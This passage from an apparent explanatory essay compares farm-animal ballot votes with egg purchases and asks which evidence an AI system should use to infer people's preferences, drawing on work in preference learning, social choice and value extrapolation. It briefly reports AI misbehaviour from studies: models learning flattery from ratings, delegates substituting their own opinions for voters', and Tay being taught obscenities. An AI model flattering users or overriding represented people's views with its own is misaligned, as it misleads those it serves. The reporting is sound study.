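| California 2008, Proposition 2 | 63% | More room for hens, sows and calves | Mainly Californian farmers | Almost the whole egg industry, by one forecast | No | Advertising against it |
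| California 2018, Proposition 12 | 63% | Cage-free eggs, more room for sows and calves, sales ban | Farmers and shoppers | Yes, but most pork came from other states | Official warning, without a figure | Pork industry, which later sued |
| Switzerland 2022 | 37% | Organic standard for all farm animals and imports | Farmers and shoppers | Yes, especially poultry farms | Yes, with claims of 20% to 40% | Farmers' union and business associations |
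| Denver 2024, Ordinance 309 | 36% | No slaughterhouses | Workers and owners of one plant, and its suppliers | One plant with 160 jobs | No, jobs were | $1.9 million against $0.3 million |
| Sonoma County 2024, Measure J | 15% | No medium or large confined-animal farms | Owners and workers of 11 to 21 farms | Yes | Unclear | Over $1.7 million, from farm groups |

Differences in the measures' scope fit the results best. The measures that passed required farmers to house animals differently, while those that failed would have closed or shrunk businesses, or forced nearly every poultry farm to change. California egg farmers had six years to comply with Proposition 2 and could do so by rebuilding their barns. Denver's ordinance would have given Superior Farms 14 months, and the company could have complied only by closing.

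Proposition 2 won easily despite a forecast that it would harm California's egg industry, so harm to local producers isn't enough by itself to explain why other measures lost. Voters may have doubted the forecast or assumed that farms would adapt. That assumption is much harder to make about a plant that the law would close.

A measure can also fail without a prominent price, as Denver's did, though price may have contributed to the defeat in Switzerland, where the likely cost per person was several times California's. The effect of campaign spending is the hardest to judge. Opponents heavily outspent supporters in both American defeats, but businesses spend most when a measure could close them, so we can't tell whether the spending or the prospect of closures turned voters away.

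Five votes are too few to separate the effects of five features that tend to occur together. Denver's two ordinances offer a slightly better comparison, because the same people voted on both on the same day. The slaughterhouse ban did 6 points worse than the fur ban. The difference might reflect the jobs at the plant or attachment to meat. It might also reflect the campaign, since only one of the three committees opposing the slaughterhouse ban also fought the fur ban.

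Campaigners choose where to put farm animal measures on the ballot, so a researcher who looked only at the votes that took place could mistake a good choice of states for widespread public support. *Resolving the Reality Gap in Farm Regulation Voting Models*, by Hopkins, McKendree and colleagues, addresses this with a two-stage model. The model estimates whether and when an American state considers a measure, and then how likely the measure is to pass if it does, using the characteristics of the state's legislature and population.

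Their data cover 19 bills and ballot initiatives adopted by 12 states. A later count by Hopkins and others, reported by NC State (2023), covers 10 laws on hens, 11 on pregnant sows and 11 on veal calves across 11 states. These laws are overwhelmingly about how farmers house animals, which fits the pattern in the table. But legislators passed some of them without a public vote, so not all of them show what voters wanted.

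Some measures that voters might well have approved never reached a vote. In Ohio, Maine and Michigan, the threat of a ballot measure was enough to start the negotiations that led to reform, according to Faunalytics' *Direct Democracy Supports Farmed Animal Welfare*. If farm groups settle when they expect to lose, the results of the measures that do reach a vote will understate public support.

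## What an AI system could infer from votes and purchases

Suppose an AI system has to work out what Ana wants from which eggs she buys and how she voted. Its designers usually assume a rule linking wants to choices, and the system looks for the wants that would make her choices most likely. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI researchers for largely assuming that behaviour reveals people's values, without considering alternatives.

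### Purchases alone and votes alone

A common choice of rule is the logit, in which people usually pick the option they value more but sometimes slip. Let *v* be how much more a dozen cage-free eggs is worth to a shopper than a dozen caged ones, *δ* the premium, and *α* how reliably she picks what she values more. The probability that she buys cage-free eggs is

*1 / (1 + e^(−α(v − δ))).*

If *α* is 0, she chooses at random. If it is very large, she buys cage-free eggs whenever *v* is above the premium.

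A single market share can't reveal both *v* and *α*. In the average Californian precinct in 2018, 15% of eggs sold were cage-free at a premium of $1.37. That fits a *v* of $1.02 if *α* is 5, but only 50 cents if *α* is 2. Choices at several prices narrow it down. Lusk's projected shares of 64%, 45% and 33%, at premiums of zero, 50 cents and a dollar, fit an *α* of about 1.3 and a *v* of about 41 cents. (Those values predict a 23% share at $1.37, more than stores actually sold.)

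A person who eats 25 dozen eggs a year and would pay an extra 41 cents a dozen for cage-free values the switch at about $10 a year. An AI system that saw only her purchases would infer that a cage ban costing her $34 a year would leave her about $24 worse off, and would predict that she would vote no.

Suppose the system has only voting data and treats a yes vote as agreeing to pay $34 a year for the ban. Since 63% voted yes, it would infer that the typical voter values the ban at more than $34 a year, over three times the value inferred from purchases.

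But one vote only slightly changes the chance that a ban passes. If the system instead applies the logit rule to the expected effect of one vote, with a one-in-11-million chance of deciding the result, Ana has so little at stake that the rule predicts she is about equally likely to vote yes or no. With the same *α*, the rule can explain a 63% yes vote only if the ban is worth about $4.6 million a year more to the typical voter than it costs her. The votes are the same in both calculations, so this absurd figure comes entirely from the assumed rule.

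### Different people with the same record

A free rider, an expressive voter, a weak-willed shopper and a shopper who wrongly thinks her eggs are cage-free can all buy caged eggs every week and vote to ban them. A shopping assistant that knew what each of them wanted would order caged eggs for the free rider and the expressive voter, and cage-free eggs for the other two. If the assistant could decide the ban on its own, it would reject the ban for the expressive voter and approve it for the other three. Their votes and purchases don't show which person is which. If the system starts by giving each explanation a 25% chance, and the record is equally likely under each, it will still give each 25% however many identical receipts it sees.

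Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem arises with any behaviour. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. Any set of wants is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the wants and always produce that behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

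Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that some of the simplest explanations are useless. Applied to Ana, these would include:

- she wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds;
- she wants nothing, and simply follows fixed rules;
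- she wants the opposite of everything she does, and always fails.

A believable account might be that the shopper cares about hens, forgets them in the shop and gives too little weight to next week. This account has to specify how strong each bias is, so it is probably longer than one without biases, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this rather than prove it. They do show that any sensible account has an opposite that is about as simple, in which she has the opposite wants and acts against them.

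They conclude that a system needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't learn these "normative assumptions" from behaviour alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

This is less discouraging than it sounds in the case of eggs. A short list of fairly believable planners could explain the vote-buy gap, and they predict different choices by Ana in situations she hasn't yet faced. A system can therefore test them against each other, as long as its designers accept that the list itself is an assumption.

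### Allowing for ignorance and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a system that allows for choices caused by false beliefs or temptation. It estimates a person's wants, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. To model temptation, it divides the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets how steeply value falls with distance. A donut therefore becomes much more attractive as the person gets close to it.

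In one example, someone eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. A system that allows only for random slips infers that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' system gives a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, partly because she took a longer route there that avoided a donut shop. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they were roughly evenly split.

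A detour is also ambiguous. In another version, a noodle shop further along the same route is closed. The walker may have been avoiding donuts, or heading for the noodle shop because she thought it was open.

The egg formula can include both kinds of mistake. Let *q* be the share of plain cartons that Ana believes are already cage-free, and let *β* again measure her present bias. The probability that she buys cage-free eggs becomes

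*1 / (1 + e^(−α(β(1 − q)v − δ))).*

The system can now infer from Ana's purchases only that *β(1 − q)v* is about 41 cents. If she makes neither mistake, *v* is 41 cents. If she thinks half the plain cartons are cage-free, *v* is 82 cents. If she also has a *β* of 0.7, *v* is $1.17, or about $29 a year, which is close to the $34 cost of the ban. All three cases imply the same purchases at every price, so to tell them apart the system would have to ask her what she believes or see what she orders a week ahead.

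Websites face the same problem when they use clicks and viewing time to decide what to show people. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares these websites to a party host who refills the bowl after a guest finishes the potato chips, even though the guest may have hoped the host would take it away.

In their model, part of the user is impulsive and keeps watching whatever appeals to it, even after the more thoughtful part has had enough. If each wanted video is worth *v* and the time it takes is worth *W*, her gain from a visit is

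*(v − W) × wanted videos − W × unwanted videos.*

Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1. If she wants five videos and watches five, she gains 5. If a change to the site makes the videos more interesting, so that she wants nine and watches nine, she gains 9. If a different change makes them harder to stop watching, so that she still wants five but watches nine, she gains only 1. The company sees her watch nine videos after either change. If the site kept her watching more than ten on average, she would be better off never visiting, and her viewing time would suddenly drop to zero.

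Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's actual preferences are those of the thoughtful part, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They suggest that companies look for other evidence, such as satisfaction surveys, what people do after a suggested break, and whether they sign up for tools that limit their own use. A grocery app could use the same kinds of evidence.

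### What happens when words and choices conflict

Newer systems can also read what people write about themselves. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 Americans chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted 13 new choices, and was right 74% of the time when given the person's past choices, 71% when given the instructions and 65% when given neither. A standard economic model using a logit rule did about as well, at 75%.

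The two sources led to different predictions about a quarter of the time. When given both, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these conflicts, and GPT-5.4 did in 49%. If the same happened with groceries, and Ana had written that she cares about hens but always bought caged eggs, the eggs her assistant ordered might depend on which company's model it used.

Ellis and Huang scored the agents on how well they predicted more choices of the same kind, which favours past choices, so the experiment doesn't show that past choices are a better guide to what people want. A system scored on predicting Ana's next carton of eggs would learn to buy caged ones. Ellis and Huang also point out that a person's true preferences may be unclear when present bias or a wish to look good makes her choices differ from what she says, and they cite Norwood and Lusk's work on the wish to look good.

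### Predicting votes and acting as a delegate

Language models now predict people's opinions fairly well. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave Claude Opus 5.5 survey answers from 1,052 Americans and two-hour interviews with them. The model predicted their answers to other survey questions with 72.8% accuracy, while the participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later. Given only demographic facts, such as age and party, the model was 60.4% accurate, barely better than always guessing the most common answer.

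The extra information did not improve predictions of choices that involved real money. In five economic games, including one in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, no version of the simulation did better than guessing the average choice. The simulated players also came closer than the real ones to maximising their own earnings. A similar system might therefore predict Ana's opinion of cages well but overestimate how much she free rides.

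Detailed personal data don't always help models predict opinions either. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 74.8% accuracy for models given extensive data on each person and 74.6% for models given only demographics, while random guessing scored 62.9%. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, found that models trained on Brazilians' choices between policies predicted their other choices better than a rule that assumed everyone follows their preferred candidate's programme. That experiment used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o predicted Czech parties' vote shares with an error in the range of late opinion polls. But a system could predict the 63% vote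 for Proposition 2 perfectly and still be unable to identify which egg buyers had voted for it.

Predicting votes from policy opinions can also go wrong. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini recommended parties to 6,022 German survey respondents based on their policy views. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them, though only 15% said they had voted for it. Gemini was asked to recommend parties rather than predict votes, and people choose parties for many reasons besides policy, but a delegate that followed its recommendations would have nearly doubled the AfD's support among these respondents.

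Several projects would have AI models take part in decisions for people. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes models that learn absent voters' preferences from their past votes, assuming those preferences are stable. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) suggests letting models vote for small investors, and *Habermolt* (2026) presents a working platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. A delegate that copied Ana's past votes would support the next cage ban without needing to know why she supported the last one. Her reason would matter if the new measure were different, for instance if it cost ten times as much.

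When an AI delegate has to work out someone's interests instead of copying her votes, its answers can reflect its own opinions. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans, including on a proposal that people should eat less meat to reduce the impact on the environment. When Claude Sonnet predicted how each person would vote on it, its answers matched its own position 54% of the time. When it estimated what would be best for each person in the long run, they matched 82% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 69% to 100%. Because the voters were invented, nobody can check whether either method represented them well.

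A model's own position can be hard to determine too. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models the official summaries of 48 Swiss federal votes from a period that includes the factory farming initiative. The models had leaned left on a policy questionnaire, but most agreed more with centrist parties on the actual proposals. Their questionnaire answers did not predict how they voted. Agreement with the real results ranged from 60.4% for Grok to 97.9% for GPT-5.4, though the models may have memorized some of the results during training.

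### Observations that would separate the explanations

Predicting the same votes and purchases more accurately can't distinguish between the explanations, so a system needs data on what people do when something changes. The table shows how someone who buys caged eggs and votes for a ban would respond to such changes under each explanation. The last row gives the closest evidence so far.

| Explanation | The ban covers more people | The price is stated | She learns how hens live | She can commit to buying cage-free | The law has been in force for years |
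|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No change | Little change, as she is willing to pay | Buys cage-free | Sees no need, as she thinks her eggs are fine | Still supports it |
| Separate citizen and consumer preferences | Little change | Support falls if she judges the cost unfair | Still buys caged | Refuses | Still supports it |
| Expressive voting | More support | No change | Still buys caged | Refuses | Would end it if the choice were hers alone |
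| Free riding | More support, up to a point | Support falls once the cost exceeds what the ban is worth to her | Still buys caged | Refuses | Still supports it if the cost is what she expected |
| Weakness of will | No change | Little change, as she already wants to pay | Still buys caged | Accepts | Still supports it |
| Evidence so far | In the cookie experiment, the gap was smaller in groups of fifty | Woolley: each extra dollar a year cut support by 1.5 to 2 points | A gap of at least 15 points remained with clear labels | Only a hint, from meat: the pig film cut advance voucher choices by 12 points and canteen purchases by less | 32.5% of egg buyers would keep their state's ban whatever they could save |

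An offer to commit in advance is the most useful test for weakness of will, and a single offer can be more informative than years of receipts. Suppose a grocery app offers Ana a three-month order for cage-free eggs that she can't cancel. Assume that a weak-willed shopper would accept 80% of the time and anyone else 10%. If the system starts by giving each of the five explanations a 20% chance, the probability of weakness of will rises to 67% if she accepts and falls to 5% if she refuses.

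Free riding and separate preferences are harder to tell apart because they differ in the table mainly on group size and price. Repeating the cookie experiment with groups of one would also help, because someone who thinks cages should be illegal might still vote for the ban.

Ana may also fit more than one row. If she free rides and also overestimates how many of her eggs are cage-free, information might change what she buys only when the premium is small. An assistant's questions can also change her answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with AI systems, so an assistant that keeps asking Ana about hens may make her care more about them.

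Suppose Ana accepts the three-month order on Sunday and tries to cancel it on Tuesday. This clearly shows that her choices change when she is about to pay, but the system's designers still have to decide which choice it should assume was the mistake.

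## Which preferences an aggregating AI should read

Suppose an AI system has to advise California on whether to keep its ban on caged eggs, and its designers want it to follow the public's preferences instead of their own. Even with a full explanation of why Ana bought caged eggs and voted against them, the system would still need a rule for whether to act on what she bought or how she voted.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the designers' task into three choices:

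- standing: whose views or interests count;
- measurement: how the system finds out what they want;
- aggregation: how it combines the answers into one decision.

Whether to read preferences from votes or purchases is a choice of measurement. Whether to count hens in their own right or only because people care about them is a choice of standing. Baum argues that designers can't leave these choices to the system, because it has to consult somebody, in some way, before it can work anything out. Similarly, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

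Baum illustrates a measurement problem with an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car could copy her driving, or it could ask her how she thinks she should drive and then drive more slowly than she does. Both methods are easy to build, and designers could claim that either one measures her "true" view. They could choose the method whose results they prefer, but then they would be making the ethical judgement they had hoped to avoid.

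With eggs, too, the choice can settle the answer. On Woolley's estimates, the median shopper would pay about $3 a year extra to eat cage-free eggs herself, while the votes suggest that the median voter would pay about $20, mostly to change what other people eat. The ban adds roughly $6 to $18 a year to the average Californian's egg bill. A system that relied on purchases would therefore recommend repeal, and one that relied on votes would keep the ban. (Some of the $20 may be for the pigs and calves that Proposition 12 also covers.)

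### Combining the answers

People can agree on how to measure preferences and still get stuck on how to combine them. Suppose three voters rank cage-free barns, furnished cages and conventional cages:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares most about hens | Cage-free | Furnished | Conventional |
| Wants cheap eggs, but thinks half measures are a waste of money | Conventional | Cage-free | Furnished |
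| Wants a compromise at a moderate price | Furnished | Conventional | Cage-free |

Two out of three voters might prefer cage-free barns to furnished cages, two out of three might prefer furnished cages to conventional ones, and two out of three might prefer conventional cages to cage-free barns. Whatever the state then chose, a majority would prefer something else. This is Condorcet's paradox, which Baum uses to show that a group may have no single view for an AI system to find.

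Developers already combine people's preferences when they train language models, often without discussing how. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. Under this rule, all three options in the egg example would tie.

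Conitzer and colleagues (2024) urge developers to draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions, when people's feedback conflicts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) applies this idea in training methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. The paper tests them on people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. In decisions about cages, such a limit could protect poor families who eat a lot of eggs, but the designers would still have to decide whether to estimate welfare from purchases or votes.

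### Purchases

The argument for using purchases is that people spend their own money on what they choose in a shop but give up almost nothing when they vote. Ana also shops every week, at changing prices, so her purchases show roughly how much she cares as well as whether she does. If her purchases are the right evidence, shops should sell both caged and cage-free eggs and let people who object to cages pay to avoid them.

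Ana voted for a change in everyone else's eggs, which shops can't sell her. The price of caged eggs also leaves out the hens' suffering. An economist could reasonably suggest that the government tax caged eggs to account for that suffering and then let people choose, but whoever sets the tax can't work out from egg sales how high it should be.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that people's choices in the moment often undermine what they say they value. For example, people say they want an honest chatbot, but they tend to rate its answers higher when it agrees with them than when it corrects them, so a system that learned from those ratings would become a flatterer.

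With eggs, the complaint is strongest when the shopper is ignorant or weak-willed. If Ana knows how the hens live and is content to free ride, her purchases don't undermine anything she values. They are good evidence of what she will pay on her own, but the state needs to answer a different question.

### Votes

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a person's welfare preferences, which concern only her own life, from her all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social reasons. Ana's choice of carton is closer to a welfare preference, and her vote is closer to an all-things-considered one. In a ballot measure, she votes directly on a rule for everyone, and her vote counts once, no matter how many eggs she eats or how much money she has. Her vote therefore seems the more relevant evidence about what the state's rule should be, and it favours keeping the ban.

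A yes vote doesn't show how much a voter cares, and some voters may not have known what the ban would cost. The obvious remedy for both problems is to tell people the cost and ask what the ban is worth to them.

The survey of egg buyers in states with bans did something close to this, and about a third of them refused to give up the ban for any saving. Baum discusses such "protected" values, which people refuse to trade. If the system takes these answers literally, it must treat each of those people as having an infinitely strong preference, along with anyone who holds that the state must never tell people what to eat. Designers can limit how strong any preference counts as being, but this misrepresents what both groups believe. They would probably have to do it anyway, because otherwise the system couldn't reach a decision.

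Organised groups can also influence votes, and they would have more reason to try if AI systems followed the results. Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could manipulate a society's combined values to bias the systems that use them. Continuous feedback may be easier to manipulate than an election. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it most, and a small group of users soon taught it obscenities.

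### What people would want if they knew more

Perhaps the system should use what Ana would want if she were better informed and more consistent, rather than her vote or her purchases. Economists and philosophers call this an idealised preference, and Harsanyi was among those who favoured it.

The idea is uncontroversial in simple cases. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the fridge. There is none, so you bring lemonade because you think he would ask for it if he could see inside. By the same reasoning, a shopper who wrongly believes her plain carton is cage-free, and would pay the premium if she knew the truth, should get cage-free eggs.

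Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies the idea to all of humanity. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act only where most people's improved wishes agree. For example, if they agreed that nobody should be poisoned but disagreed about pizza toppings, it would prevent poisoning and not interfere with toppings. The proposal is meant for a far more capable system than a shopping assistant, and Arbital advises against trying it on the first such AI.

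A better-informed Ana would know the drawbacks of cage-free barns as well as those of cages. She would also have more self-control, so the system would ignore any purchase she regretted. We still can't tell from this whether she would think the ban worth its price. If she and most other people would, the ban stays.

The designers' assumptions could determine the answer. In the German canteen experiment, the film about pigs changed what students bought for only about a week. The "informed" student could be the one who has just seen the film, or the same student two weeks later, who has had time to calm down or perhaps to stop thinking about it. Baum similarly asks how long the process should run and whether people should reflect alone or together. He also doubts that more reflection always gives better answers. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the view that having children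 is wrong, which few people would consider an improvement on common sense. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of Yudkowsky's proposal, adds that there are astronomically many ways to extrapolate what someone wants.

A designer could try several methods and rely only on the conclusions they share. Arbital suggests something similar for a person with circular preferences. If her answer depends on how the problem is explained to her, it suggests falling back on simpler evidence, such as what she picks when she sees every option at once. This is sensible, but in the case of cages it might leave the system with only the votes and purchases it started with.

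Kazeev and Phan would keep only part of this approach. They want AI systems to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful whatever people prefer, and to adapt to people's values within those limits. An assistant that followed their rules would correct Ana's belief that her caged eggs were cage-free. But how much more to pay for a hen's comfort seems to be one of the value trade-offs they leave open. Their rules would give people better information but would not determine whether an AI should follow people's votes or their purchases.

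### Rules that people agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems shouldn't target preferences at all. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are useful as evidence of those values, but an AI system shouldn't simply maximise them. Gabriel (2020) proposed that an AI system do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find that hard to put into practice, and suggest instead that the people affected negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays.

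This partly resolves the conflict between Ana's vote and her purchases, because different systems can use different evidence. People might agree that a shopping assistant should tell its customer how the hens live and then buy what she chooses. They might also agree that a system advising the state on farm law should give more weight to votes and public debate. This is close to Sagoff's distinction between wants and judgements.

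It is less clear what happens when people disagree, as San Francisco and Modoc County did on Proposition 12. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a system could follow rules that people *would* agree to, and that agreeing on a few rules is easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) likewise proposes that AI systems approximate such an agreement when working it out in full would take too much time or effort. But whoever models the bargaining can influence the result, just as whoever models a hypothetical preference can.

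Real deliberation avoids some of that guesswork. Bakker and colleagues (2022) trained models to find statements that people with different views could agree on. In 2023 Anthropic published Collective Constitutional AI, a method for training a language model on principles drawn from public input. A panel of ordinary Californians considering cages could hear from farmers, vets and poor families, see pictures of the barns, and learn the likely price of eggs. They would then know more than most shoppers or voters do.

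It is uncertain whether panel members would become kinder to hens. Goodin's account of public argument suggests they would. Yet when Rethink Priorities gave people arguments for and against a slaughterhouse ban, far fewer supported it than in earlier polls. Baum also notes that groups can suffer from groupthink and favour their own members. And panel members, like survey respondents, don't pay for the rules they recommend. An organiser could at least ask them to follow their proposed rule when buying their own eggs, and count how many did.

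### Counting the hens

Under all of these approaches, hens matter only as much as people care about them, because hens can't vote, shop or negotiate. Baum notes that robots already manage livestock in some places. If robots learn their values only from people, they could continue the harm done on factory farms, and even make it worse where management's priorities replace a farmhand's empathy. If robots also learned from the animals, they might find ways to treat the animals better without producing less food, although some conflicts would remain.

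Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, would extend Yudkowsky's proposal to every being that can feel, including animals and possible future digital minds. He asks us to imagine an AI system that extrapolates only what men want, or only what the head of the company that built it wants. Those people might come to care about everyone else after thinking about it, but nobody else would want to depend on that. Animals would depend on humans in the same way under Yudkowsky's version, and factory farming is a reason to be less confident that humans would come to care about them.

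Arbital defends extrapolating only humans' preferences. If concern for animals is right, people who knew more would come to share it, and if they wouldn't, building it in could make a mistake permanent. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange. And a minority that cares intensely about animals could still protect them, because most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligent AI could meet human needs.

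The last argument is weaker for cages today, since Californians save money when hens stay in them. Giving more weight to minorities with intense preferences is also dangerous, as Yudkowsky concedes in a later note that credits Thomas Cederborg. Under one bargaining rule, a small group that sincerely wanted to make others suffer could demand almost anything in return for not doing so. Moret thinks the animals' desire to avoid severe suffering would outweigh strange wishes.

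If the system counts hens' interests directly, it should mostly use Ana's preferences about her own welfare, which her purchases show better than her vote does. Her vote already includes her concern for hens, and adding that concern to the hens' own gain would count the same benefit twice, except where cages actually upset her and a ban would bring her relief. The best argument for using votes is that they bring hens' interests into the decision, but this applies only when the system doesn't count those interests directly.

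Evaluating the ban then requires the same calculation Ana would make in Harsanyi's test if she could turn out to be a hen. There is roughly one hen per person, so the ban is worthwhile if a year outside a cage is worth more to a hen than $6 to $18 is to a person.

Nobody knows how to make that comparison precisely. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* cites an estimate that a human's capacity for welfare is between one and about 100,000 times a chicken's. The ban is probably well worth it at the low end of that range, but at the high end the hens barely affect the result. Researchers can watch what hens do or scan their brains, but Baum warns that they would need sweeping assumptions to turn the results into values. A hen that leaves a cage for a barn also reveals a preference, but she does so without knowing about the barn's higher death rate, just as Ana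 doesn't know about the cage.

Moret doesn't claim that developers should try his proposal now. A system that counted animals but misjudged their suffering could do great harm, and a fight over including animals might leave them worse off. Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, argue only that AI systems should avoid harming animals when this has no significant cost. In a 2026 reply to critics, listed on PhilPeople, they agree that the degree of concern could vary with what the system is for. What their principle requires here then depends largely on whether $6 to $18 a year is a significant cost, and a poor family may answer differently from a rich one.

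*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trains language models to associate being a helpful assistant with compassion for animals, and includes a public test of 26 animal welfare questions. Anima International suggests training on practical cases where advocates mostly agree, such as a company's purchasing agent that chooses higher-welfare eggs at a reasonable extra cost.

One research team found that most current models call animal welfare important when asked. The models differ most in whether they keep to that position when it conflicts with another goal or the user pushes back. A developer who tests a model only by asking about its values would miss this difference, which is much like the gap between Ana's vote and her shopping.
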